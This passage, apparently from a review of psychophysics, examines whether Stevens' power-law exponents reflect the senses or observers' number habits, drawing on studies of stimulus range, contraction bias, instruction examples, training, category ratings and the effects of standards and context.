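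Poulton and Teghtsoonian agree on the arithmetic but explain the roughly constant response range differently. Poulton attributes it to a habit of people answering questions, which makes the exponents artefacts. Teghtsoonian attributes it to how the senses are built, so that the exponents measure dynamic range. Stevens treated the exponent as a property of each sense and did not require the subjective spans to be equal. On his view, the near-constancy of the products of exponent and log stimulus range across 21 continua is a large coincidence.

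One weakness in Teghtsoonian's argument was that Stevens had chosen the stimulus ranges. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian therefore had 20 observers choose their own. For each of five continua, the observers found the weakest and strongest stimuli they considered acceptable and reasonably comfortable to judge in an experiment. At least two days later, they did magnitude production, adjusting the stimulus to match each of nine numbers from 1 to 35. The exponent predicted by the theory is 1.53 divided by the logarithm of the observer's chosen range. The table shows medians.

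| Continuum | Log of chosen range | Predicted exponent | Exponent from magnitude production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 2.22 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Heaviness | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| Vigour of sniffing | 0.89 | 1.72 | 2.13 |
| Force of handgrip | 0.85 | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| Electric shock | 0.50 | 3.06 | 2.62 |

The predictions are good, and none of their parameters came from these observers' number matches. But the numbers from 1 to 35 span about 1.53 log units. An observer who remembered the weakest and strongest stimuli from the earlier session, and matched them to 1 and 35, would have agreed perfectly with the predictions whatever their senses were like.

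Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian replied by examining the continuum each observer had judged first, before learning what numbers to expect. The exponents from first and later judgements did not differ reliably. But each comparison had only four or five first judgements, and in all three comparisons large enough to check, the later exponents were closer to the prediction. For shock, the median exponent was 2.21 when judged first and 2.76 when judged later, against a prediction of 3.06. The samples are too small to show whether memory caused the shift. Agreement with other laboratories is better evidence for loudness, handgrip and shock, where earlier magnitude-production exponents were similar. For sniffing, the only earlier exponent was 0.8, from magnitude estimation, and the discrepancy worried the experimenters too.

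### How often words occur in English

Both readings fit the sensory data, so Rubin (1976), in *Frequency of occurrence as a psychophysical continuum*, tested a continuum that isn't tied to a sense organ. People can estimate how often a word occurs in English, and their estimates follow a power function of the counted frequency. If the exponent comes from a general habit of spreading numbers, people should show that habit here too. Teghtsoonian's theory is about the senses, so it gives no prediction for word frequency.

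Rubin took 0.70 as a representative exponent, from an experiment in which the most common word was 300,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Multiplying this exponent by the log of the frequency range gives 3.83, which corresponds to a response range of nearly 7,000 to 1. The sensory average is far lower, at 1.53, or 34 to 1. If the observers had kept to that average, the exponent would have been only 0.28.

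His other evidence is Ekman's fraction, the proportion by which apparent magnitude grows over one just noticeable difference. If Weber's fraction is c, the stimulus grows by a factor of 1 + c and the apparent magnitude by a factor of (1 + c)ⁿ, so Ekman's fraction is (1 + c)ⁿ − 1. Teghtsoonian had found it to be about 3 per cent on every sensory continuum he checked. Rubin gave 12 students pairs of words on cards and asked which word was more frequent. Weber's fraction was 3.3, so a word has to be more than four times as frequent as another before people reliably notice the difference. With an exponent of 0.70, Ekman's fraction for word frequency is about 1.8, some 60 times the sensory value.

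Rubin concluded that people judge word frequency on a different subjective scale from sensations, and that the results favour Teghtsoonian. The results count against a universal habit of using a range of about 34 to 1, but they give Teghtsoonian's theory less support, because it makes no predictions about words. The conclusion also depends heavily on the exponent of 0.70. Rubin derived an exponent of 0.34 from another psychologist's data on three-letter words. Over a range of 300,000 to 1, that exponent would give a product of 1.9, well inside the sensory band.

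The 3 per cent figure may be more useful to Teghtsoonian than the word data. If one just noticeable step always raises the apparent magnitude by 3 per cent, and the stimuli in a typical Stevens experiment span a subjective ratio of 34 to 1, then every such experiment covers the same number of steps, about 120 (log 34 / log 1.03). Experimenters can count those steps by asking only which of two stimuli is stronger, so habits with numbers cannot affect the count. A constant count would be a fact about the senses, but it would not validate the exponents, because exponents produced entirely by a habitual response range would also yield a constant Ekman's fraction. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian note that other researchers have attacked the proposal.

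### Changing the range within one sense

The most direct way to separate the effect of the stimuli from that of the sense is to test the same sense with different stimulus ranges. If the exponent depends only on the sense's dynamic range, it should stay the same when the stimulus range narrows. If it depends only on the stimulus range because observers always use the same range of responses, it should rise in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the stimulus range.

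By the 1970s it was fairly clear that the exponent changes with the range of stimuli. *On scales of sensation* (Marks, 1974) gives the usual finding as "the smaller the range, the larger the exponent". *Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents* (Fagot and Pokorny, 1989) reports that the Teghtsoonians found such effects in 1978 for both loudness and distance, even without a standard. The Teghtsoonians' model from that year uses the ratios of stimuli and responses to separate the effect of range from an underlying exponent that, in theory, stays constant.

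Rubin describes how the dispute narrowed. In 1973 Teghtsoonian showed that the range of stimuli within an experiment affects the exponent, but that changing the range within one sense cannot produce differences as large as those between senses. Poulton agreed in 1975, though he still regarded the exponents as artefacts. Marks' list of loudness experiments fits this compromise. Exponents for sound pressure from magnitude estimation and similar methods vary across studies by a factor of about two, with a median of 0.54. This variation is large for a supposed constant, but much smaller than the tenfold difference between the exponents for brightness and electric shock.

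A later experiment applied electric shocks of 1.0 to 5.5 milliamperes to the forearm and had subjects match them with noise, numbers and handgrip. It gave an exponent of 2.26, against Stevens' 3.5. Multiplying each exponent by the logarithm of its stimulus range gives about 1.7 for both experiments, so the drop in the exponent is what a fixed response range predicts. But the experiments also differed in where the current entered the body and in how the experimenters corrected the judgements, and either difference could have changed the exponent.

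An experiment that varies the range of stimuli can produce different exponents even if observers respond to each stimulus in exactly the same way. A wide set usually includes weaker stimuli than a narrow set, so the two sets will have different slopes if the log-log curve is not perfectly straight. Fagot and Pokorny found that magnitude estimates of loudness and heaviness gave different exponents for different, equally wide segments of the stimulus set. Changing the range also tends to change the spacing between stimuli.

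Ward, Armstrong and Golestani (1996), in *Intensity resolution and subjective magnitude in psychophysical scaling*, tested the effect of range by comparing responses to the same tones in a narrow and a wide set. Each set had ten tones, including six that were in both, from 61 to 76 decibels in steps of 3. The other four lay just outside these six in the narrow set, which spanned 27 decibels, and much further out in the wide set, which spanned 57. Each observer judged one set on one day and the other on the next, and half of them began with the wide set. They judged every tone about 60 times a day. The experimenters calculated the exponents from the six shared tones alone.

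In magnitude estimation, the mean exponent was 0.476 in the narrow set and 0.318 in the wide one. In cross-modality matching, where observers adjusted a light to match each tone, the exponent fell from 1.071 to 0.759. All 18 observers, including six who sorted the tones into categories, had lower exponents in the wide set. Since the same observers judged the same middle tones in both sets, the surrounding tones must have changed their judgments.

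With a fixed response range, the magnitude-estimation exponent would have fallen from 0.476 to 0.476 × 27/57, or about 0.23. It fell to 0.318, roughly three fifths of the way. This fraction overstates how fully observers adapted, because in the wide set a line through all ten tones would be steeper than a line through the middle six.

The results for the narrow set are even stronger evidence against a habitual span. Twenty-seven decibels is only 1.35 log units of sound pressure, so observers who used a 34 to 1 range of numbers for it would have had an exponent of 1.13. The actual exponent was less than half that, and the fitted line implies a response range of only about 4 to 1. People evidently notice when sounds vary little and use a narrower range of numbers, though not as narrow as a constant exponent would require.

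The matching results make it unlikely that the effect comes only from habits with numbers, since those observers gave no numbers. Perhaps people spread out any kind of response, including settings of a light. The effect could also begin in hearing itself. Ward and colleagues discuss a theory in which the auditory system works like an amplifier that lowers its gain around loud sounds to prevent distortion. Lower gain would make the middle tones softer and harder to tell apart, and both happened in the wide set. They proposed testing this by extending the range downwards only. The loudest tone, and therefore the gain, would then stay the same, so gain could not explain any remaining change in the exponent. If the amplifier theory is right, observers can be reporting loudness accurately even when the exponent shifts, because loudness itself has changed. This would count against a single universal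 exponent.

### An exponent that did not move

In vision, however, Gottesman, Rubin and Legge (1981) found that the range of stimuli made almost no difference to the exponent. In *A power law for perceived contrast in human vision*, they had observers judge how strong the contrast looked in striped patterns that shaded smoothly from light to dark. Contrast is the difference between the highest and lowest luminance divided by their sum. One group judged 12 patterns with contrasts from 0.006 to 0.60, a range of 2 log units, and another judged 12 patterns from 0.05 to 0.60, just over 1 log unit. In both sets, contrast increased in equal ratios. After subtracting the threshold, they found exponents of 0.65 for the wide range and 0.64 for the narrow one.

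The next table compares this result with the loudness experiment. The predictions for each final column start from the exponent in the other set.

| Experiment | Change of stimulus range | Starting exponent | Predicted if the response range is fixed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness, magnitude estimation | 27 to 57 decibels | 0.476 | 0.23 | 0.318 |
| Loudness, matching to a light | 27 to 57 decibels | 1.071 | 0.51 | 0.759 |
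| Contrast, magnitude estimation | 2 to about 1 log units | 0.65 | About 1.5 | 0.64 |

If the exponent depended only on the sense, the starting and observed values would be equal, as they nearly are for contrast. These observers did not keep to a preferred range of numbers across sets of stimuli. On the fitted lines, the response range shrank from about 49 to 1 for the wide set to about 5 to 1 for the narrow one.

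A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, because different people judged the two sets, with only about ten in each group. Individual exponents in the wide-range group ran from 0.41 to 1.08, enough variation to hide a change of perhaps 0.15 in the average. A shift as large as the one in loudness should still have shown up, since it would have raised 0.65 to nearly 1. There is no settled explanation for the difference between the loudness and contrast results. One possible reason is that the loudness observers judged hundreds of tones from each set and had time to learn its limits, whereas the contrast observers made only 48 judgements.

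In the contrast experiment, observers saw every pattern four times, and the wide-range group's exponent rose with each pass, from 0.58 to 0.66, 0.76 and 0.80. The reported 0.65 is therefore an average over a drift much larger than the difference between the exponents for the two ranges. Gottesman and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suspected that the eye might have adapted to the patterns, which would make the faint ones look fainter, but they had arranged the timing to minimise this.

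The spacing of the stimuli also affected the slope. When the contrasts rose in equal steps instead of equal ratios, most of them were bunched near the top of the logarithmic axis, and the line bent, with a slope of 0.91 in the crowded upper part and 0.58 below. When the stimuli were bunched at the bottom instead, the slope was 0.52 in the upper part and 1.04 below. Observers seem to use more of their response range where there are more stimuli, as though trying to give each one a different number.

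These details help explain a disagreement among earlier studies of contrast. Several laboratories had reported that perceived contrast is proportional to physical contrast, an exponent of 1, but some had spaced their stimuli in equal steps, which raises the exponent. Another study had found exponents of 0.58 for broad stripes, 0.66 for medium stripes and 1.71 for very fine ones. It had shown the fine stripes at only five contrasts, covering 0.6 log units, compared with 1.5 for the broad stripes and 1.25 for the medium ones. Multiplying each exponent by its range gives 0.87, 0.83 and 1.03, so the observers had used a similar range of responses for all three stripe widths. Gottesman and colleagues thought the narrow range and small number of stimuli could account for the high exponent, though they allowed that the exponent might really rise for very fine stripes.

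## How the form of the answer changes the exponent

In a hypothetical experiment, three groups of observers judge the same four stimuli, each ten times as intense as the one before, so the strongest is 1,000 times as intense as the weakest. The largest number the first group gives is 10 times its smallest. The ratio is 100 for the second group and 1,000 for the third.

| Stimulus intensity | Numbers spanning 10 to 1 | Numbers spanning 100 to 1 | Numbers spanning 1,000 to 1 |
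|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 21.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exponent | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Each column forms a straight line on a log-log plot, so a good fit does not show which exponent is right. Apart from rounding, squaring the numbers in the 10 to 1 column gives the 100 to 1 column, and cubing them gives the last column. The three groups' results are therefore consistent if observers' numbers form only a logarithmic interval scale, but inconsistent if the numbers form a ratio scale.

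Stevens' argument holds only if the range of responses comes from the sensations. Experimenters can check this by keeping the stimuli the same and changing something on the response side, such as the numbers they mention in the instructions, the observers' training or the kind of answer they ask for.

### Poulton's models and biases

Over about twenty years, Poulton catalogued how such choices affect judgements. His 1968 article *The new psychophysics* set out six models for magnitude estimation, which tie the exponent to features of the experiment such as the stimulus range, the position of the standard and the numbers available to observers. Observers who think in whole numbers and learn that the strongest stimulus counts as 10 can answer only with the numbers 1 to 10, so over a stimulus range of 1,000 to 1 their exponent cannot exceed 1/3. If the weakest stimulus counts as 10 instead,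 their answers have no upper limit, and the exponent can be much higher.

In a 1979 article and a 1989 book, *Bias in Quantifying Judgments*, Poulton described tendencies that affect judgements of any quantity. People who are unsure pull their answers towards the middle of the range. They also spread their answers over whatever scale seems available, move up in bigger steps once the numbers get large, and carry habits over from one condition to the next. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, note that Poulton thought experimenters could and should avoid such effects.

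The pull towards the middle, which Poulton called contraction bias, leads observers to rate weak stimuli too high and strong ones too low. This flattens the line, so magnitude estimation gives too low an exponent. The psychologist H. L. Hollingworth had already described the tendency in 1910, writing that judgements of time, weight, brightness and much else "gravitate toward a mean magnitude". Some of the best evidence for contraction bias comes from Stevens' own laboratory.

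### Giving numbers and adjusting stimuli

Stevens and Greenbaum (1966), in *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment*, reported that observers shorten the range of whichever variable they control. In their simplest demonstration, the observers gave no numerical judgments. Ten observers heard a noise lasting between 0.3 and 5 seconds and then switched off a red light when it seemed to have lasted as long. On average, they left the light on for 0.34 seconds to match the shortest noise and 4.09 seconds to match the longest. The noises covered a range of about 17 to 1, but the matching lights covered only 12 to 1. When the observers controlled the noise instead, their settings covered only 9 to 1.

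Observers shorten the range of whichever variable they control, including when one of the two variables is number. In magnitude estimation they control the numbers, which lowers the exponent, whereas in magnitude production they control the stimulus, which raises it.

| Judgement | Exponent from estimation | Exponent from production | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of a noise, ten observers | 0.87 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
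| Duration of a light, ten observers | 0.93 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| Loudness of a noise, one observer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The geometric mean is the natural compromise because it cancels a bias that is equally strong in both methods. Suppose that an observer without this bias would give an exponent of n, and that the bias shortens the logarithmic range of whatever the observer controls to a fraction f of its proper length. Estimation then gives an exponent of fn and production gives n/f, so their product is n² and their geometric mean is n. For the duration of the noise, f is 0.85. For the single listener, one of two whom Stevens and Greenbaum picked for their extreme results, f is only 0.67.

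The calculation works only if f is the same in both tasks, and Stevens and Greenbaum doubted that it would be. An observer can say any number, but a loudspeaker has limits and people avoid turning a sound up until it hurts. Because the tasks differ so much, Stevens and Greenbaum thought the two errors were unlikely to cancel exactly. They concluded only that magnitude estimation tends to underestimate the exponent and that production, where feasible, can supply an upper bound.

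The difficulty of the task also matters. In one experiment on matching brightness to loudness, observers had to wait more than eight seconds between stimuli. The two lines differed more there than in a second experiment, where observers could see the light and hear the noise whenever they liked. The effect does not seem to depend on observers learning the set of stimuli first, because it appeared even in group results when each person made only one match.

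Stevens and Poulton therefore agreed on the existence and direction of contraction, but disagreed about how much damage it does. For the duration judgements, the damage looks repairable, since both averages are close to 1. The loudness listener is a harder case. The geometric mean of 0.6 equals the standard exponent for loudness, but Stevens and Greenbaum warned that it might not be the best value for this person, and that number matching alone could not settle the question.

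### Numbers suggested in the instructions

Observers tend to spread their answers over the available scale, which raises the exponent if the scale is wide and lowers it if the scale is narrow. In magnitude estimation, observers are supposedly free to choose their own range, but the instructions usually contain examples that can suggest one.

Mellers and Birnbaum tested the effect of those examples with small squares containing between 12 and 90 dots. They asked 363 students to estimate how dark each square looked compared with a standard, which counted as 100. The examples went up to 300, meaning three times as dark as the standard, for about half the students and up to 900 for the rest. The experimenters encouraged everyone to use numbers beyond the examples if they wanted to.

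When the 12-dot square was the standard, students who had read the higher examples gave the 90-dot square an average of 746. That square has 7.5 times as many dots, so the exponent calculated from these two squares is almost exactly 1. Students who had read the lower examples gave much smaller numbers to the same squares. An observer who gave the 90-dot square 300 would have an exponent of 0.55. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that observers' freedom to choose their range is "largely illusory", and that exponents may depend more on the design of an experiment than on sensation. They noted that G. H. Robinson had reached similar conclusions in a 1976 article on how instructions bias the exponent.

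Stevens' own instructions also contained examples. In a 1962 loudness experiment, listeners read that a noise three times as loud as the first should get a number three times as large, and a noise one fifth as loud a number one fifth as large. Nobody can say how much these modest ratios affected the result, but the dot experiment suggests that examples of 50 times and one fiftieth would have produced a steeper line.

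In *Generation of multiple ratio scales with a fixed stimulus attribute*, Baird, Kreindler and Jones (1971) told observers which number belonged to the strongest stimulus. Eighty Dartmouth students, in eight groups of ten, judged ten lines between 0.81 and 25.12 inches long, a range of 31 to 1. All the groups first used ordinary magnitude estimation, with the shortest line as 1, and gave exponents between 0.86 and 1.02. The experimenters then gave seven of the groups a number for the longest line as well, told them it need not match the physical lengths, and asked for numbers that seemed appropriate given the two ends.

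| Number given for the longest line | Exponent if observers follow it exactly | Observed exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 5.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 13.11 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 30.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 97.06 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 956.24 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| 29,577 | 3.00 | 2.55 |
| None | – | 1.00 |

The observed exponents cover nearly the whole range that Stevens found between brightness and electric shock, even though the students looked at the same ten lines throughout. Baird and colleagues argued that the power function cannot be a distinctive property of the sensory system if people can produce so many different power functions for length.

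The slopes are not very surprising, since the experimenters largely determined them by fixing the numbers for the shortest and longest lines. It is more informative that, in the five groups with the smaller numbers, the points for the eight lines in between fell close to a straight line. People can evidently stretch or compress their answers by a constant power when asked, without practice. In the two groups with the largest numbers, however, the points did not form a straight line. The fit for the 956 group would give the longest line about 1,700, almost twice the number the students had been told. The results that follow a power law well therefore cover slopes from 0.31 to 1.24, a factor of four.

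A defender of Stevens could reply that these students were following a rule, not reporting how long the lines looked. That seems fair, and Baird and colleagues did not claim that exponents are unrelated to the senses. They suggested a different explanation for Poulton's finding that narrow stimulus ranges go with high exponents: experimenters may narrow the range when a sense has a high exponent, to keep the numbers manageable. If people's number habits stay roughly constant across experiments, differences between exponents can still reflect differences between senses.

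### Going up in larger steps

People often count in ones up to 10, in tens up to 100 and in hundreds after that. An observer who wants to say "one step louder" may go from 8 to 9, from 80 to 90 or from 800 to 900. Poulton called this the logarithmic response bias. Because the steps get larger as the numbers do, the answers increase too quickly at the top and the exponent rises.

This habit could produce a power law even if sensation follows Fechner's law. Suppose that each tenfold increase in a stimulus feels like an equal step, as Fechner's law implies, and that the observer doubles the number at each step, giving 10, 20, 40, 80. The answers then follow a power law exactly, with an exponent of log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. The straight line on the log-log plot would come from how the observer uses numbers.

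A second experiment by Mellers and Birnbaum bears on this possibility. They showed 80 other students pairs of the dot patterns. Some rated the difference in darkness on a scale from −90 to 90. Others estimated the ratio, using 100 for equally dark patterns, 200 for one twice as dark as the other, and 400 and 800 for four and eight times as dark. The ratio answers were roughly an exponential function of the differences, so adding a fixed amount to the difference multiplied the ratio answer by a fixed factor. Going up in larger steps would produce this pattern. But the examples in the instructions doubled each time, so the students may have learned the pattern from them.

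The order of the pairs is better evidence than the shape of the curve. Suppose that two patterns have felt darknesses of 1 and 2, and two others have 8 and 10. The first pair has the larger ratio (2 against 1.25), but the second has the larger difference (2 against 1). People who can judge both ratios and differences should therefore order some pairs differently under the two instructions. The students put them in very nearly the same order. Birnbaum (1980) used data from nine experiments to test whether people make one kind of comparison or two, and found strong support for a single kind, whichever instruction they receive.

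Birnbaum believes that this comparison is subtraction, but the matching orders alone cannot show that, as Warren Torgerson pointed out in 1961. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) restate his argument that if people have only one way of comparing two stimuli, one experimenter can call it a ratio and another a difference, and they will derive two different scales of sensation from the same data. This is a more serious problem for Stevens than a biased exponent, because he needed observers to judge ratios when he asked for ratios, and here the instruction seems to have changed only the numbers they gave.

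### Training and transfer

Observers carry the scale of numbers they used in one task into the next, which Poulton called transfer bias. This bias moves the exponent in a later condition towards the exponent in an earlier one, so an experiment that gives the same people both a wide and a narrow range of numbers can underestimate how much the range affects the exponent.

Researchers have produced this transfer deliberately through training. In 1981, M. C. King and G. R. Lockhead used feedback to teach listeners different number scales for the same sounds. Ross (1997) cites Lockhead's later report that manipulating the response range could change the slope of the power function by a factor of three.

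West, Ward and Khosla (2000), in *Constrained scaling*, trained people to judge the loudness of 1,000-hertz tones on scales with exponents of 0.30, 0.60 or 0.90. Over a stimulus range of 60 decibels, these exponents correspond to response ranges of about 8, 63 and 500 to 1. The observers then used the scale they had learned to judge either 65-hertz tones or lights, without feedback. On every other trial they still judged a 1,000-hertz tone with feedback, to keep them from drifting away from the scale.

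Untrained observers differ widely in how they use numbers, which makes it hard to tell whether a patient with an unusual exponent has unusual hearing. Training on a common scale was meant to address this problem, and it greatly reduced the differences between observers. The learned scale carries over from one sense to another, although the exponent for the new stimuli still depends on their range.

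Experimenters can train a listener to use an exponent of 0.30 or 0.90, so the absolute size of an exponent must depend partly on a convention about numbers. Untrained exponents aren't necessarily arbitrary, because people may share a convention from years of using numbers in daily life. Consistent with this dependence on convention, cross-modality matching fixed the exponents only relative to one another. West and colleagues in effect chose the exponent for one continuum and measured the others against it.

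Poulton's remedy for transfer was to use a different group of people for each condition, but groups who have seen different things use numbers differently. Mellers and Birnbaum used separate groups in the dot experiment, so they could check whether the groups' answers were consistent. Multiplying the darkness ratio of the 27-dot square to the 12-dot square by that of the 90-dot square to the 27-dot square should give the ratio of the 90-dot square to the 12-dot square. With examples up to 900, the product was nearly 16, but the group that compared the 90-dot and 12-dot squares directly had said about 7.5. When the same people judged all the pairs in the second experiment, their ratios were reasonably consistent with this rule.

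### Sorting stimuli into categories

In 1957, Stevens and Eugene Galanter compared category ratings with magnitude estimates on about a dozen continua. On continua such as loudness, the ratings rose quickly for weak stimuli and flattened for stronger ones, so they were closer to Fechner's logarithmic law than the estimates were. In 1958, Stevens classed category rating, along with tasks such as finding a midpoint, as a method for building interval scales, and magnitude estimation and production as methods for building ratio scales.

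In the loudness experiments that Marks listed, category rating and other interval methods gave a median exponent of 0.27 for sound pressure, half the 0.54 from ratio methods. With an exponent of 0.54, the tone midway in loudness between tones of 40 and 80 decibels would be at 70 decibels. With an exponent of 0.27 it would be at 66, and under Fechner's law it would be at 60.

Stevens considered the ratings biased, like midpoint judgements, because people give faint stimuli too many categories. Critics could argue instead that the estimates are distorted, because people take larger steps when they use large numbers, and that ratings on a short scale, such as 1 to 7, avoid the problem. The curve relating ratings to estimates does not by itself show which of the two is distorted.

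Marks proposed that both scales are valid, but that ratio methods measure the magnitude of a sensation and interval methods measure how dissimilar two sensations are. Suppose a listener rates the loudness of three sounds as 1, 2 and 3, but then says that the second sound is more similar to the third than to the first. In Marks' view, the listener has switched from judging magnitudes to judging dissimilarities and has not made a mistake.

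This explanation accounts for the two answers that careful experimenters kept getting, but it requires people to be able to judge in two different ways, and Birnbaum's tests found only one. It also implies a stable relation between the two scales, such as the factor of two between the median exponents. Hagerty and Birnbaum thought it reasonable that, for both ratings and estimates, the rule people use to turn a sensation into an answer depends on the range, spacing and frequency of the stimuli. On that view, the two scales have no fixed relation, and the factor of two results from the particular experiments psychologists have run.

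### Context as a nuisance or as part of judgement

By 1971 Stevens knew about most of these effects. He wrote that they "rate no better than a nuisance" and distracted psychologists from the fundamental principles. According to Marks, he argued that a balanced average over many ratio-scaling experiments could still give a valid scale. Averaging works well for contraction but is less useful when most experiments share a bias. If nearly every experimenter suggests ratios such as three times and one fifth, the average will include their effect.

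Mellers and Birnbaum took the opposite view, that people always judge a stimulus among other stimuli, so a theory of judgement has to include the context and predict its effect. They divided the process into a sensation and a response function, which turns the sensation into a number, and asked which of the two the context changes.

The experimenters varied the spacing of the dot counts. All observers saw the same six patterns, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots, plus five others that had between 14 and 23 dots in one set and between 47 and 77 in the other. Under Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, this spacing should affect the ratings because people compromise between dividing the range evenly and using each part of the scale equally often.

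For example, the 27-dot pattern lies about 40 per cent of the way from 12 to 90 dots on a logarithmic scale. If felt darkness grows with the logarithm of the number of dots, dividing the range evenly would give the pattern about 41 on a scale from 1 to 100. Using all parts of the scale equally would give it 70 in the set with many light patterns, where it is the eighth lightest of eleven, and 21 in the set with many dark patterns, where it is the third lightest. An even compromise between the two methods would give it 56 in the first set and 31 in the second.

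Ratings on both the 5-point and 100-point scales had the general shape that the theory predicts. Changing the spacing of the stimuli distorted magnitude estimates in a similar way to the ratings, which is a problem for Stevens' claim that category scales are the biased ones.

Judgements of pairs helped to show where the distortion arises. In the set with many light patterns, ratings of single patterns differed more between 12 and 18 dots than between 60 and 90. In the other set, they differed more between 60 and 90. If the surrounding patterns had changed how dark each one looked, students who judged the differences directly should have shown the same reversal. They did not, and the scale values that Mellers and Birnbaum derived from the pairs were almost the same in both sets. Context had therefore changed the response function, not the felt darkness.

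Stevens was right to expect a stable sensation beneath the shifting numbers, at least for these patterns, but Mellers and Birnbaum seem to have the stronger argument. Stevens took his scales from the numbers that people give to single stimuli, and context affects those judgements most. Every experiment has some range, spacing and set of examples, so none can reveal the numbers that people would give without any context.

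Mellers and Birnbaum's third experiment casts doubt on Stevens' evidence from cross-modality matching. Students compared the darkness of dot patterns with the size of circles, and also judged the total intensity of each pair. This time the range and spacing of the dot patterns did change the scale values derived for them. Mellers and Birnbaum suggested that people who compare two senses compare relative positions, so that a light seems as bright as a weight is heavy if the two stand equally high in their own sets.

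Observers who matched stimuli by their relative positions in the range would produce much the same matches as Stevens' exponents predict. If they lined up the strongest squeeze with the strongest stimulus and the weakest with the weakest, the exponent for matching handgrip would be the logarithm of the range of grip divided by the logarithm of the range of the other stimulus. With the ranges that Poulton listed, this gives 2.1 for electric shock, 0.29 for loudness and 0.17 for brightness. Stevens' exponents predict 2.06, 0.35 and 0.19. The comparison is rough, because those ranges come from the magnitude-estimation experiments and not from the matching experiment. Even so, the success of Stevens' predictions about matching cannot rule out that people were judging where each stimulus stood in its set.

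## Effects of the standard, the first stimulus and earlier answers

Observers who judge where a stimulus stands in its set have to learn the set during the experiment, so their judgments can depend on the order of the stimuli as well as on which stimuli are used. A listener may compare a tone with the experimenter's standard, with the first tones of the session or with the tone just before. Each comparison can change the numbers the listener gives, and some also change the exponent of the power law.

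### The standard and the modulus

The choice of standard and the number assigned to it can both change the exponent. If an observer judged ratios perfectly, neither would affect it, because changing either would only multiply every answer by a constant. Fagot and Pokorny cite several experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which a standard from the middle of the range gave a higher exponent than one near either end. Stevens stopped using a standard because he was worried about such effects.

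A simple error can produce the pattern. A listener whose true exponent for sound pressure is 0.40 might judge nine tones 6 decibels apart and exaggerate every difference from the standard. The listener's numbers are too large for louder tones and too small for softer ones, in each case by a factor of 1.25. A least-squares line through the standard then has a slope of 0.51 if the standard is the middle tone, but 0.46 if it is the softest. The error is the same size for every other tone, so it raises the slope more when the tones are closer to the standard, as they are when the standard is in the middle.

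Fagot and Pokorny tested whether an experimenter can correct for such errors. Twelve people compared tones covering 48 decibels, and weights from 75 to 500 grams, with a standard called 100. The standard was the third, fifth or seventh of the nine stimuli. Their model is

R = α(S/S*)ⁿ,

where S* is the standard and α is a bias. Each standard has one α for stimuli above it and another for stimuli below it, which makes six for each sense.

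| Standard | Loudness, no correction | Loudness, corrected | Heaviness, no correction | Heaviness, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third of nine | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| Fifth | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| Seventh | 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

The correction removes nearly all of the standard's effect, partly because Fagot and Pokorny estimated each bias from the same answers they were correcting. They compared a ratio judged directly with the same ratio calculated through another standard. The result still shows that a few constant errors are enough to explain why the exponent shifted.

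In 1983 the Teghtsoonians found that individuals' loudness exponents from magnitude estimation correlated reliably with their exponents a week later. When the experimenters used a standard and changed the number assigned to it (the modulus) between two runs in the same session, the correlation was no longer reliable. People apparently adjust to a new modulus in different ways, perhaps because a small modulus leaves few whole numbers below it.

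The exponent can still vary across the stimulus range when there is no standard. Fagot and Pokorny's twelve observers also did magnitude estimation without a standard or modulus. Their average exponent for loudness was 0.38 for the three softest tones, 0.35 for the middle three and 0.57 for the loudest three. For heaviness, it was 1.15 for the four lightest weights and 0.83 for the four heaviest. Both differences were statistically reliable, but there were no reliable differences when the tones were split into halves or the weights into thirds.

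Individual observers' exponents look less consistent in magnitude estimation. Observers with a high exponent for the four softest tones did not tend to have a high exponent for the four loudest (the correlation was −0.15, compared with 0.54 in the corrected ratio judgements). Each exponent rests on only a few stimuli, so chance errors would have weakened both correlations. The observers also did magnitude estimation first, when they had less practice, though Fagot and Pokorny found no sign that the observers' early answers were more erratic than their later ones.

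### Judging each stimulus by itself

In 1980, J. J. Zwislocki and D. A. Goodman proposed absolute magnitude estimation as a remedy. The experimenter gives no standard or modulus and asks observers to judge each stimulus on its own. Zwislocki and Goodman thought that people already have a fixed link between numbers and sensations, learned in everyday life. If so, the numbers would form an absolute scale, which is stricter than a ratio scale because the experimenter cannot change the unit. An observer for whom 7 is the right number for a tone could not equally well call it 70. The first stimulus an observer judges should therefore not affect the scale.

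Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, tested this with white triangles projected on a dark screen. In their first experiment, four groups of ten students each began with five triangles from a different part of the range and judged the others later. One group began with triangles of 1.5 to 24 square centimetres, and another with 48 to 768. Before seeing any other triangles, the group that began small gave its largest triangle about 4.4 on the fitted line, while the group that began large gave its smallest about 2.4, although that triangle had twice the area. The other two groups, which began with 6 to 96 and 192 to 3,072 square centimetres, disagreed in the same way.

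Reviewers objected that the instructions were not close enough to Zwislocki and Goodman's, so in a second experiment Foley and colleagues asked 20 students to match their impression of a number's size to their impression of a triangle's size, and to ignore their earlier answers. Half the students saw the five smallest triangles and then the five largest. The other half saw the five largest first. The table gives geometric means.

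| Triangles | Students who began with the small set | Students who began with the large set |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 24 cm² | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 768 to 12,288 cm² | 54 | 14 |

The students who began with small triangles gave the large ones numbers nearly four times as high as the other group did. The gap for the small triangles was narrower and not statistically reliable. Foley and colleagues suggest that people start near the middle of the range of numbers they expect to use, to leave room for both smaller and larger stimuli, and then try to stay consistent.

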